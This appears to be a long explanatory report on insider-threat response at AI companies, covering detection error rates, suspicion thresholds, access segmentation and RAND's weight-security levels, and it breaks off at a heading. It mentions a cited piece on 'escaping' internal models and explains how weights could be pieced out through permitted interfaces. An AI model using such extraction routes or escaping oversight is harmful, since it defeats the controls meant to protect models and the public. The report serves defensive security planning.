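# Insider-threat response at AI companies: limiting access to code and model weights while ordinary work continues

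## Insiders, accounts and what an AI company has to protect

Insider-threat response is the branch of corporate security that deals with harm from insiders, meaning people, including contractors, with authorised access to a company's systems, premises or information. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guidance page from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, also includes people who once had access or who simply know a lot about the organisation. It counts harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so an insider need not have bad intent.

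Insider threats are a more serious problem for companies that build large AI models than for most software firms, because so much of these companies' value is in a few files and ideas. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks insiders among the most significant risks for the theft of model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. In 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would limit access to weights "to those whose job function requires it" and set up a "robust insider threat detection program" (quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). OpenAI cited its commitment to the White House when it advertised for an insider-risk manager in early 2024. The two promises cover access and detection, but not what a company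 should do in the hours after it detects a problem.

### An engineer's morning

An engineer who maintains the code her company uses to train its models might work on a laptop that the company owns and manages. The security team can install monitoring software on that laptop, force updates, and lock or erase it remotely. The team can usually do far less on her own phone.

An employee signs in with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key. This step, called authentication, checks that she is who she claims to be. Each system she then tries to open separately checks what her account may do there, such as read a folder, change a file or start a training run. This second check is called authorisation. A thief who gets past authentication in her name can do everything her account is authorised to do.

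Next she copies part of a repository to her laptop, edits it and sends the changes back. A repository stores code and its history, and some companies keep most of their code in one repository, called a monorepo. In a Reuters report carried by NDTV in November 2026, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that the company worked this way and that anyone with access to its code could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own job. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the monorepo does not contain the model weights.

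Where the company has switched recording on, each of these steps leaves an entry in an access log with the account, the time, the action and usually the device and network address. Outbound traffic is anything sent from the company's systems to the outside world, such as an email, an upload to a private cloud drive or code sent to a public website. The company can also record this traffic and set technical limits on what may leave, where it may go and how fast. Security staff call these limits egress control.

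All these records identify only accounts, so an investigator has to work out the person and the motive from other evidence.

### Four explanations for one log entry

An investigator who finds that the engineer's account copied far more of the training repository than usual has at least four different explanations to consider.

A malicious insider may steal a company's technology or sabotage its work. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of taking thousands of pages about the company's AI technology. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the closing report of a US research programme, lists accusations of code theft against engineers at Tesla and Yahoo. It also cites a Chinese press report, relayed by Reuters, of an intern who allegedly sabotaged the training of a model by altering code. Some malicious insiders are already hostile when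 they are hired. *AI Security Priorities* describes people who obtain remote IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures, sometimes working through "laptop farms", where an accomplice keeps the company's laptops running for workers who are elsewhere.

She may have been careless. CISA separates negligence, where somebody knows the rule and ignores it, from accident, such as a mistyped email address. In March 2026 Anthropic published more than 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code, and over 1,000 related files, on a public site where developers share software. The company blamed "human error" and said no customer data was affected, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic accidentally publishes Claude Code source code for anyone to find*. An investigator who judged by volume alone would have mistaken the release for a serious theft.

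Suspicious activity on an employee's account may be someone else's doing. A compromised account is a legitimate account that someone other than its owner controls. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers broke into ChatGPT accounts belonging to several OpenAI employees and from there reached some internal systems, including the monorepo. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. CISA's list of insider types has no separate entry for compromised accounts, but Security Magazine lists them as one of three types, alongside malice and negligence. A separate category seems right for responders, because the employee is a victim and probably the company's best witness.

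An employee may also share information for a reason she thinks legitimate. If she believes that her company is breaking the law or taking a danger lightly, she may collect documents for a director, a regulator, a lawyer or a journalist. Neither CISA's list nor Security Magazine's includes this kind of employee, and CISA lists "unauthorized disclosure of information" alongside espionage as harmful behaviour. Yet the motive can be concern for security. According to Reuters, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo in 2023 on how China could infiltrate the company, and shared it with some board members after an outsider had hacked into OpenAI. The log entry for opening and copying a file could be identical whether the employee meant it for a board member or for a journalist outside the company.

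*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), lists whistleblower reporting and protection among the measures a company should have at the second of its five security levels. The study does not explain why, but presumably staff who trust an internal reporting channel have less reason to take documents out of the building.

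SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* quotes Rex Booth, head of security at SailPoint, as saying it is "incredibly difficult" to tell malice, mistakes and compromised accounts apart when the credentials are legitimate. SailPoint sells identity management software, so Booth has a commercial interest in saying this, but the point holds regardless. He also wants to count AI agents as insiders. The term is better kept for people, though agents do make logs harder to interpret, because a program that an engineer starts under her own account on Friday afternoon may still be copying files after she has gone home.

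### What there is to lose

How worrying the log entry is depends on what the account could reach.

| Asset | Where it is | How a company can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very large files on servers | Someone copies the files out, or misuses the model where it stands |
| Source code | Repositories and engineers' laptops | Bulk download, accidental publication, hidden changes |
| Research ideas and architectures | Documents, chat channels, code, people's heads | Memory, a conversation, a photographed screen, a change of employer |
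| Credentials | Laptops, password stores, sometimes the code itself | Deceptive emails, malicious software, a key left in a shared file |
| Customer data | Databases and support tools | Bulk export, idle browsing, a compromised account |
| Conversations | Meeting rooms, calls, chat channels | Eavesdropping, recording, loose talk |

The size of model weights helps the defender. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a thief would need about four and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. That is long enough for somebody to notice if they are looking. The files also don't need to be on laptops, and the earlier RAND framework for weights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend, restricts them to servers from its second level upward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that no confirmed, publicly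 documented theft of model weights was known as of December 2025. This is mildly reassuring at best, since a company may fail to notice a theft or choose not to announce it.

An insider can also do damage with a model without copying it. Researchers who test models often work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safeguards of the public product. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* raises the possibility of a malicious employee using such a model for a large cyberattack, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) adds the development of biological weapons. Neither reports an actual case. A company that only monitors its outbound traffic for large files would miss this kind of misuse.

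Research ideas and model weights pose very different security problems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define "algorithmic insights" as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, and note that some of the most valuable are also among the smallest. The attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, could have leaked in an overheard phone call. They conclude that technical controls alone cannot protect such insights. Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, while a stolen idea is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. That person can then apply it to every later model as well.

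The twenty experts the RAND team consulted worried most about human sources, meaning staff whom an adversary bribes or deceives and staff who talk too much. The ranking reflects their opinions in a workshop and follow-up interviews, and it does not measure how often such losses happen.

Security staff use the term "blast radius" for everything that one account could read, copy, change or destroy if somebody misused it. The larger the blast radius, the more harm a stolen credential can do. The RAND experts judged that even the weakest attackers in their scheme, roughly one person with a few days and $1,000, could feasibly exploit exposed credentials.

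Customer data and conversations get less attention in the writing on AI security, though recent incidents have involved both. In late October 2026 a start-up, Cathedral Systems, said that it had hacked into Anthropic and reached chat channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic user account records. Federal prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer hid a recording device in an executive conference room. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) reports that meetings there often covered product plans, research and dealings with government. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports that the engineer's lawyer has said he will contest the emerging account, and that OpenAI says it has no indication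 that the engineer improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

### Prevention, detection and response

Security teams divide their work into prevention, detection and response, and CISA's guidance for employers follows the same order, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guidance Targets Insider Threat Risks*. Prevention makes misuse harder before anyone attempts it. Its main rule is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access needed for the current task. Detection means noticing that something may be wrong, for example through an alert on unusual copying or a worried colleague. Response then covers limiting the damage, finding out what happened and putting things right, which includes restoring access to anyone who did nothing wrong. CISA wants legal and human-resources staff on the team as well as security staff, and in September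 2026 it revised its longer guide to add advice on hybrid and remote work and on employees who leave on bad terms, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

A company cannot improve its response much on the day it needs one, because a security officer can only use controls that somebody built earlier. If the engineer's account opens a repository containing nearly all the code, and the permission system treats that repository as a single unit, the officer can only leave her access alone or remove all of it. If the company split the code months ago into compartments, each open only to named people, the officer can remove her access to the compartment at risk and leave her the rest. Evidence also depends on earlier preparation, since nobody can check what the account read in August if the system did not start recording reads until October. Nothing the company does later can make her forget what she has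 already seen.

How much damage an insider could do on the day of an alert depends mostly on old decisions, many of them made for convenience by people who were not thinking about insiders. Some of these decisions take a long time to reverse. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place formal compartments at their third level, where they expect staff to begin to feel the constraints. They warn that the isolated facilities and vetted personnel of the highest level can take years to arrange.

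### Friday, six o'clock

In the hypothetical case, the alert about the engineer arrives at 6 p.m. on a Friday. Her account has copied a large part of the training repository, and she is not answering her phone. The security officer on duty cannot yet tell which of the four explanations above is right.

The company could do nothing until Monday. That is the right choice if the employee was backing up her work before a holiday. But if a thief is using her account, he has the whole weekend, and moving even a very large model's weights might take him only one evening.

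The company could limit her access by closing the training repository and the weights to her account and blocking large uploads, while leaving her email and ordinary code alone. An innocent engineer would then lose some work and get an awkward phone call. But the officer might block the wrong things, because he is guessing at what the person behind the account wants. A guilty engineer may also notice the change and start deleting evidence. The company can limit access this way only if it separated access to these systems beforehand.

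The company could suspend her, which cuts off all access through her account. If she is a thief, that protects the files best, although it does not recover anything already on a private phone. If somebody stole her account, a suspension treats the victim as a suspect, and the real intruder may still have other accounts that nobody has checked. If she was gathering documents for a regulator, it will look like retaliation, whatever the officer intended. Suspending her could also disrupt work, because she may be the only person who knows how to rescue a training run that fails on Saturday night.

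The company could instead lock everyone out. This would make sense if the officer had grounds to think that an intruder controlled many accounts or the system that grants access. But if the officer had only one alert about one engineer, a lockout would stop the whole company's work, possibly including that of colleagues who could explain what she was doing. There would also be no emergency access unless the officer had arranged it in advance.

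## How much suspicion justifies a restriction

The security officer cannot establish by six o'clock who copied the training repository, but he can estimate how likely it is that something harmful is going on. He can then weigh that probability against the harm each response would do if he is wrong. Suspicion here means that probability, written p. Nobody will know p exactly, but one chance in ten calls for a different response than one in a thousand, and the word "suspicious" could describe either.

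He also has to define which event p refers to. If he is considering closing the repository to the engineer's account, p is the probability of theft by her or by somebody using her credentials, because closing it stops both. But a stolen account would be a reason not to suspend her. He can therefore be justified in restricting an account well before he is justified in acting against its owner.

### From anomaly to finding

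An anomaly is activity that is unusual for a person or a role, such as an engineer downloading ten times her normal amount. Most anomalies are harmless. An alert is an anomaly, or a match with a fixed rule, that software sends to an analyst because it crosses a set threshold. If the security team lowers the threshold, it gets more alerts even if staff behave the same way.

Reasonable suspicion, a working standard that employers can borrow from the law on police stops, requires human judgement. An analyst has reasonable suspicion when she has looked into the alert, can write down specific facts that point to harm, and has checked the obvious innocent explanations. A finding is the conclusion of an investigation in which the employee had a chance to respond to the evidence.

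Even a company's finding can remain in dispute. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 about a week after examining their phones, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI said its investigation found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information. The researchers reject that account, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

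### The usual signals

Download volume is easy to count but not very informative. In its dispute with Apple over hardware secrets, OpenAI alleges that a departing employee sent more than 100 files to personal accounts, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI sues Apple over data theft for new device*. Apple denies the allegations. The Justice Department's original charges against the Google employee convicted by a jury in January 2026 involved over 500 files. An engineer can download more files than that by copying one ordinary repository. The destination of the files and any attempt at concealment seem more informative. xAI's lawsuit against a former engineer alleges that he copied files to a personal storage device, renamed and compressed them, and deleted system logs, according to Business Today's *Elon Musk's xAI sues former engineer over leaking Grok secrets*.

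Access outside a person's role is a better signal if the company has defined roles narrowly. When most engineers can open most of the code, as current and former staff said was true at OpenAI, an engineer who reads another team's project doesn't stand out. Searches can reveal more. According to a court filing cited in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, the engineer accused of bugging a conference room had used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

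An employee's imminent departure raises the odds of theft. Gelman, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management*, cite a figure from DTEX, a company that sells insider-risk software, that 15 percent of departing employees took sensitive intellectual property. Even if DTEX is right, 85 percent did not. Where the employee is going probably matters too. Apple let one senior hardware executive stay for months after he gave notice in late 2023, but in June 2026 it quickly showed out another who was leaving for OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *‘LOL, I found out I can access the network storage’*. In the recorder case, agents arrested the engineer three days before he was due to take a one-way flight to Riyadh, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. His lawyer says he had booked the flight earlier and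 was not a flight risk.

Physical evidence can come close to proving wrongdoing while revealing very little about who was responsible. When OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper behind a television on September 30, the team could be nearly certain that somebody had done something wrong, but the room had no camera. According to the Los Angeles Times's account of the criminal complaint, cameras elsewhere had recorded the engineer nearby, and a camera newly placed in the room then recorded him checking behind the television. A court has yet to test these claims.

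Tips from colleagues can suggest a motive, which logs don't record, but they can come from a grudge or a misunderstanding. The colleague who knows the most may be the least likely to report what they know. Apple alleges that a former engineer told a friend who still worked there that he could still reach its file servers after leaving, and that she then helped him get more.

Security teams also look for money trouble and resentment towards the employer. Gelman and colleagues list both among the signs of an intentional insider, but many honest people have one or the other.

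### How often detectors are wrong

The most realistic measurement of error rates comes from Google. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that the company has used since 2018. When an employee opens a document, a database table or an internal web service, the software compares the people she works with to the people who have recently opened the same item, and it assigns a high score if the two groups differ greatly. An engineer outside the hardware team can therefore trigger an alert by opening one chip design that normally only that team reads, although a rule based on the volume of access would miss her.

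Fifteen Google employees volunteered to spend two weeks looking for secrets outside their own work, including unpublished AI research and model weights, while the rest of the company worked as usual. With analysts examining ten people a day, out of a workforce of more than 100,000, the detection system could find three or four of the fifteen and would miss at least eleven. Its false-positive rate, the share of innocent employees flagged, would be below 0.01 percent a day. Ten examinations a day is still 3,650 a year, nearly all of them of innocent people if malicious insiders are rare.

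The background activity was real, but the attacks were simulated, and the calculation assumes that an analyst recognises an attacker on sight. Kantchelian and colleagues also concede the system cannot detect misuse that looks like everyday work. This is a serious gap for an AI company, because a researcher stealing the weights of the model she trains would look much like one training it.

Most academic studies have less evidence to work with. The standard test set, the CERT dataset, consists of computer-generated logs from an imaginary organisation. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) notes that these logs contain no chat threads or descriptions of code changes, which modern companies produce in bulk. Kantchelian and colleagues add that ordinary behaviour in the dataset is too predictable, so studies that rely on it may understate false alarms. *Chimera* (2025) says that without realistic data, detectors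 often have high false-positive rates and work poorly when moved from one organisation to another.

*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports cutting false positives on the CERT logs from 79.72 to 6.32 a day by requiring supporting evidence before raising an alert. A stricter baseline produced only 0.42 false positives a day but caught almost none of the insiders. The CERT logs are synthetic, although the paper describes them as data from a real enterprise.

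Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025), in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, used the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 to write logs in which 1 percent of the messages were insider threats, then tested how well language models could find those messages. Sonnet 3.7 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4o, though having written the logs may have helped it. Newer models may do better. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) argues that AI agents could take a user's role and current task into account as an analyst does, but acknowledges that existing rules and learned models still produce far more false positives than analysts can review. Neither paper measured error rates on real insiders in a working company.

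### Fifty innocent people and four or five guilty ones

Even a good detector flags mostly innocent people when malicious ones are rare. If a hypothetical company has 5,000 staff, 5 of them malicious, a detector that catches 90 percent of malicious staff and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would flag about 50 innocent people and 4 or 5 malicious ones.

- Malicious staff flagged: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
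- Innocent staff flagged: 4,995 × 0.01 ≈ 50
- Share of flagged staff who are malicious: 4.5 / 54.5 ≈ 8 percent

An officer who hears that the detector is "90 percent accurate" may well conclude that a flagged employee is 90 percent likely to be guilty. This mistake, known as the base-rate fallacy, ignores how rare guilt was to begin with. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false-alarm rate is therefore the limiting factor in a detector's performance. In the invented example, catching all five malicious employees would raise the share of flagged employees who are malicious to only 9 percent, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise it to about 47 percent.

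More evidence helps in the same way. If the officer learns something about the flagged engineer that is ten times as common among thieves as among other staff, the odds of guilt rise tenfold, from about 1 in 11 to nearly even. An unanswered phone on a Friday evening adds almost nothing. The odds multiply this way only if the new fact is independent of the first. An engineer finishing a project before a deadline may download a lot, work at midnight and open another team's code, and an officer who treats these as three separate warnings is counting the same deadline three times.

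### The threshold for acting

Eight percent sounds too low to justify doing anything to anyone. Whether it is depends on the costs. Let C be the cost of restricting an innocent person, and B the loss that the restriction averts if the person is guilty. Restricting everyone with suspicion p wastes (1 − p) × C on average and saves p × B. It is worth doing when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

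p > C / (C + B).

Suppose the officer could close the training repository and the weights to the engineer's account for the weekend. Using invented figures, this would cost $20,000 in lost work and goodwill if she is innocent and avert a $10 million loss if she is guilty. The restriction is then justified when the probability of guilt exceeds 20,000 / 10,020,000, or about 0.2 percent. An 8 percent suspicion is about 40 times that threshold.

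Suppose a full suspension would cost a further $500,000 if she is innocent, because a training run would fail without her and she might resign. If she is guilty, it would prevent a further $2 million in losses, since the first step has already protected the most valuable files. Suspension is then justified only if the probability that she is guilty exceeds 500,000 / 2,500,000, or 20 percent. The officer should close the repository and leave the rest of her access in place.

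Each step's added benefit has to justify its added cost over the milder step before it, which is why the formula favours mild, reversible measures early on. Comparing suspension with doing nothing sets the threshold too low, at about 4 percent, because it counts $12 million in averted losses against $520,000 in costs when the milder step would provide most of that benefit for $20,000. If the company applied the mild step to everyone its detector flagged, it would waste about $1 million on innocent staff and avert $45 million in losses. Suspending them all would waste another $25 million to avert another $9 million.

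Mild measures also give a company time to find out more. Doctors face a similar choice when they are unsure of a diagnosis, and *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for it. Below the lower one the doctor withholds treatment, above the upper one she treats, and in between she orders a test. The camera in the OpenAI conference room was a test of this kind. Once the company knew about the recorder, it could presumably hold sensitive meetings elsewhere, so watching for a few days risked little. Waiting is much riskier while someone is copying files. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies how long to wait before responding, because acting on every alert is too expensive and ignoring alerts makes the detector useless. An officer who has closed the repository can reasonably wait longer.

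### Where the formula is weak

Nobody can say with much confidence what stolen weights or a leaked research idea would cost, and part of the harm could fall on people outside the company. The officer can partly avoid this problem by working out how small B would have to be to change his decision. At 8 percent suspicion, the mild restriction is worthwhile if it averts a loss of more than about $220,000, so he doesn't need to know whether the true figure is $5 million or $5 billion. The suspension is worthwhile only if it averts about $5.5 million more than the mild restriction would, which is much more open to argument.

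Very large values of B produce absurd results. In the invented company, a random employee has a 0.1 percent chance of being malicious. If suspending a malicious employee averted a further $500 million in losses, the formula would justify suspending every employee, even without an alert. A value that large probably includes the full worth of the company's secrets, when B should include only the losses this step would prevent, not those from files that have already been taken. The same result is less absurd for restrictions that cost little. If closing a folder to an employee is worthwhile when nothing is known against her, and she doesn't need the folder, she should not have had access in the first place.

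The formula also treats each alert as a separate event, but real detectors run all the time. If the invented detector ran every month and its mistakes were random, about 11 percent of innocent staff would face at least one false alert in a year. But mistakes are unlikely to be random, because staff with family abroad take more long trips and book more one-way tickets. If the detector wrongly flags 5 percent of them instead of 1 percent, and they are no more likely than others to be malicious, the chance that a flagged person in this group is malicious is under 2 percent, not 8. A false restriction also does more harm each time the same people suffer it. This arithmetic supports the request by the lawyer in the recorder case that the public not draw conclusions from his client's Saudi nationality.

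Finally, a guilty person may notice the restriction and react. In a case from February 2025, prosecutors allege that a government contractor deleted a database minutes after their employer dismissed his brother, and then asked an AI tool how to clear the logs. PC Gamer's *AI tools spotted in the history of two accused of destroying government* reports that the two men allegedly tried to destroy 96 databases in total.

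The officer can allow for this by multiplying the harm a warned suspect might do by the chance that he notices the restriction, then subtracting the result from B. With a 50 percent chance of another $4 million in damage, B falls from $10 million to $8 million, and the threshold for the mild step rises only from 0.20 to 0.25 percent. But if the suspect can still delete something worth more than the restriction protects, B is negative and no level of suspicion justifies the restriction. The officer then needs a different step, perhaps one that first removes the suspect's ability to delete.

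### Who should decide

No single department knows all the numbers. Security staff can estimate p from the logs and judge what the account could still reach. Human resources knows whether the engineer has resigned, is on leave or has filed a complaint. Legal counsel can say whether she might be collecting documents for a regulator and what the company can lawfully do about it. The research lead can say whether copying half the repository is normal before a big training run and what will break if she loses access.

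CISA's updated guide also recommends including IT and privacy staff in the group, according to Security Today (2026). Other CISA guidance, as summarised by Inside Privacy, adds specialist insider-threat analysts. Neither list includes anyone from research. That is understandable in advice for all kinds of organisations, but an AI company without a research lead in the group would have to guess C.

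A mixed group also corrects for the security officer's incentives. An officer deciding alone will tend to restrict too much, because he may lose his job for missing a theft but probably won't for needlessly restricting ten engineers.

A group can't meet at 6 p.m. on a Friday, however, so it is sensible to let the duty officer take mild, reversible steps alone, since these require little suspicion, and have the group review them within a day or so. A suspension should require agreement from security, human resources and legal beforehand, because a mistaken one can do serious harm.

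The engineer's manager should not decide alone. He may like her, or depend on her to meet a deadline, and so play down the evidence. He may warn her without meaning to, be involved himself, or be the person she has been complaining about. One of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed has said he believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, which OpenAI denies. A company would find such a charge much harder to answer if the manager the employee had criticised made the decision.

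Unless the group has reason to suspect the manager, it should still question him early, because he may have asked her to make the copy. If he is also the research lead, a senior researcher from another team should take his place in the group.

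## Dividing access to code, weights and research documents

The mild restriction that the duty officer can impose alone depends on segmentation, which means dividing systems and information in advance so that each account can reach only part of them. Companies use segmentation to put least privilege into practice.

Segmentation limits what each employee can open, whereas monitoring shows how people use the access they have, and egress control, one of Anthropic's ASL-3 measures, limits what can leave. If an engineer's account cannot open the model weights, she cannot copy them, even when nobody is reading the logs. If it can open them, monitoring may reveal that she copied them, and egress control may stop her from sending them out. Neither is much use if she reads a two-page description of a new training method and remembers it, so the company has to protect such a short document by keeping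 her from opening it.

Segmentation is weakest against people who misuse material they need for their jobs. A researcher who trains a model has to work with it every day, so the company can only limit what she can do with it.

### From a job title to a single file

The usual starting point is role-based access control. An administrator defines a role such as "training engineer", attaches permissions to it and assigns people to it. When an engineer moves to another team, the administrator changes her role and doesn't have to find her old permissions one at a time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place role-based access control at the second of their five levels. Roles tend to accumulate permissions, however. If one training engineer needs an unusual dataset, adding it to the role is quicker than making an exception for her, but then every training engineer can read it.

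A company admits people to a compartment individually, not by role, so two engineers with the same role can belong to different compartments. At the second level described by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, dividing research this way is mostly informal, with team leads sharing sensitive work only with people who need it. At the third level, the company keeps a list of members for each compartment and gives it a codeword that reveals nothing about the contents. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement for that compartment, and the permission system keeps everyone else out. The restrictions have to cover discussions as well as files, because a member could otherwise paste a restricted file's contents into a company-wide chat channel.

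People also accumulate access over the years as they change teams and nobody removes their old permissions. Time-limited access expires without anyone having to remove it. An engineer asks to use a system, gives a reason, and gets access for perhaps four hours. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) recommends that nobody have permanent access to the systems through which staff use the weights. A thief who controls the engineer's account can make the same request. The time limit helps mainly by shortening the period in which a stolen credential is useful, and the request leaves a record of the stated reason.

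Multi-party authorisation requires at least one other person to approve a sensitive action. If an engineer changes the code that controls access to the model weights, the system holds the change until a colleague has read and approved it. RAND recommends this for all sensitive code. It also recommends that several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, approve each deliberate copy of the full weights, for example when the company opens a new data centre. It warns against ways to bypass the rule, such as a "force submit" option or a second route to the same files.

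The rule offers little protection if the second person approves changes without reading them, or if an intruder controls two accounts and can supply both signatures. For companies that expect attacks by states, RAND therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the weight-access code takes effect, so that other staff have time to see it and object. Counting only working hours would be better, because a change proposed at 6 p.m. on a Friday could otherwise take effect on Saturday evening, before most staff had seen it.

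### Using a model without reading its weights

Most researchers need to run a model or train it further, and can do both without seeing its weights. RAND therefore advises companies that want protection from their own staff to let even authorised users reach the weights only through an interface that makes copying difficult. A company can build such an interface in three ways.

The company can offer researchers a fixed set of functions that its security team has checked. For ordinary use, a researcher sends text in and gets text back. For further training, RAND suggests two functions. One takes the researcher's inputs and returns the results from the model's final layer. The other takes corrections to those results, called gradients, and returns the matching corrections to the inputs. Checking such functions is hard because a harmless one can become dangerous when used repeatedly. For example,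 one call to a function that returns a single weight by its position reveals almost nothing, but calling it for every position reveals all the weights. RAND also warns against letting researchers run the model with their own choice of loss function, which calculates the score that training is meant to reduce, because a competent engineer could use the results to extract the weights.

Alternatively, researchers can run any code they like on a sealed server that lets very little data out. RAND suggests, as an example, a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher and a limit of 50 accounts. The earlier trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, but a thief could compress each parameter to half a byte and still have a decent model of 500 gigabytes. Copying it out would take almost 42 years with one account, or ten months with all 50. RAND also suggests, as an example, keeping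 the total output per year below 1 percent of the weights' size. For the compressed model that is 5 gigabytes, but 50 accounts using their full quotas could take out 600 gigabytes a year. The two examples are therefore inconsistent for a model of this size, and only the limit on total output protects against several accounts working together.

The last option is a room where engineers can do whatever they want with the weights, as long as no storage device enters or leaves. The room's network has no outside connection, and its computers have no working USB ports. This suits the most unpredictable research, but it is expensive and difficult to offer to many people.

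RAND concedes that popular software for debugging and for studying a model's internals meets none of these conditions, because it gives the user the full weights. A company that adopted the advice would have to rebuild some of the tools its safety researchers rely on. The interface also does not stop an insider from misusing the model without stealing the weights.

### Five security levels

RAND sorts its recommendations into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to which attackers each level should be able to stop. Every level includes the measures from the levels below it.

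| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions to control of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic protections such as a second proof of identity at sign-in |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers; access for the relevant development team; a log of every use |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces; limits on the number of people; multi-party authorisation |
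| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state agencies | Physically separate storage; output limits built into hardware; a delay on code changes |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised physical access for everyone |

A company that meets RAND's SL2 cannot claim to be protected from its own employees. RAND deliberately excludes insiders from that level, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system there. SL3 covers insiders along with criminal gangs, because defending against either takes a similar investment. An employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service is a harder case, since the operations of state agencies fall under SL4 and SL5.

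The SL3 advice is that at most 100 people should be able to run arbitrary code on the weights under an output limit, at most 50 should be able to use the isolated room, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. Anyone with access to the weights should go through extensive screening every six months.

These limits are informed guesses. RAND interviewed 32 experts, two of whom specialised in insider threats, but did not test whether a company where 20 people can copy the weights loses fewer models than one where 60 can. Some of the experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND argues that better interfaces make the number matter less. This seems right, because a hundred people who can only send text to a model are less of a danger to the weights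 than five who can copy the file.

Experts disagreed more about SL4 and SL5. A few thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, and a few thought nothing would seriously hinder a determined major power. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not be achieved with what was then available.

### Work since 2024

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, is the most detailed attempt to make the top security level, SL5, possible. Its participants include staff of AI companies, data centre operators, chip suppliers and national-security specialists, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to.

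*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft standard by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), puts the weights of the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves". These are small sealed areas inside a larger company network that has no connection to the outside. The models are trained, run and studied within an enclave, which contains as little software as possible and runs only code that the company has tested and signed. A researcher who wanted to study a model's internals therefore could not write a quick script and try it the same afternoon. Experiments that AI systems carry out by themselves run outside the enclaves, elsewhere on the company network.

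The draft also sorts staff into five tiers, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each higher tier. Two people must authorise critical operations on the protected models. Only staff in the top tier may enter the secure areas without an escort, and even they must work under a two-person rule. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any private company can vet people well enough for this, or whether governments would have to help. They also note that current AI hardware has no mechanism to stop somebody from combining individually permitted operations to get data out. This is a more general form of the problem with the single-weight function.

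*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme for moving from SL3 to SL4 by making it take days to years, instead of minutes to hours, to steal model weights undetected. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach SL5, the top level. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST published the first public draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which examines threats and security gaps and makes basic recommendations.

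It is hard for outsiders to tell how much of this companies have adopted, or to check a company's claim that it restricts access to its models. In a May talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4 and some well behind. She said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, which SL2 rules out. This is her own estimate, now well over a year old, and she noted that the companies do not publish this information. Security chiefs or their deputies at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft, but the draft states that contributors do not necessarily endorse it. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, companies either treat AI facilities like ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls, with no consistent basis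 for checking them.

### OpenAI's tents and its monorepo

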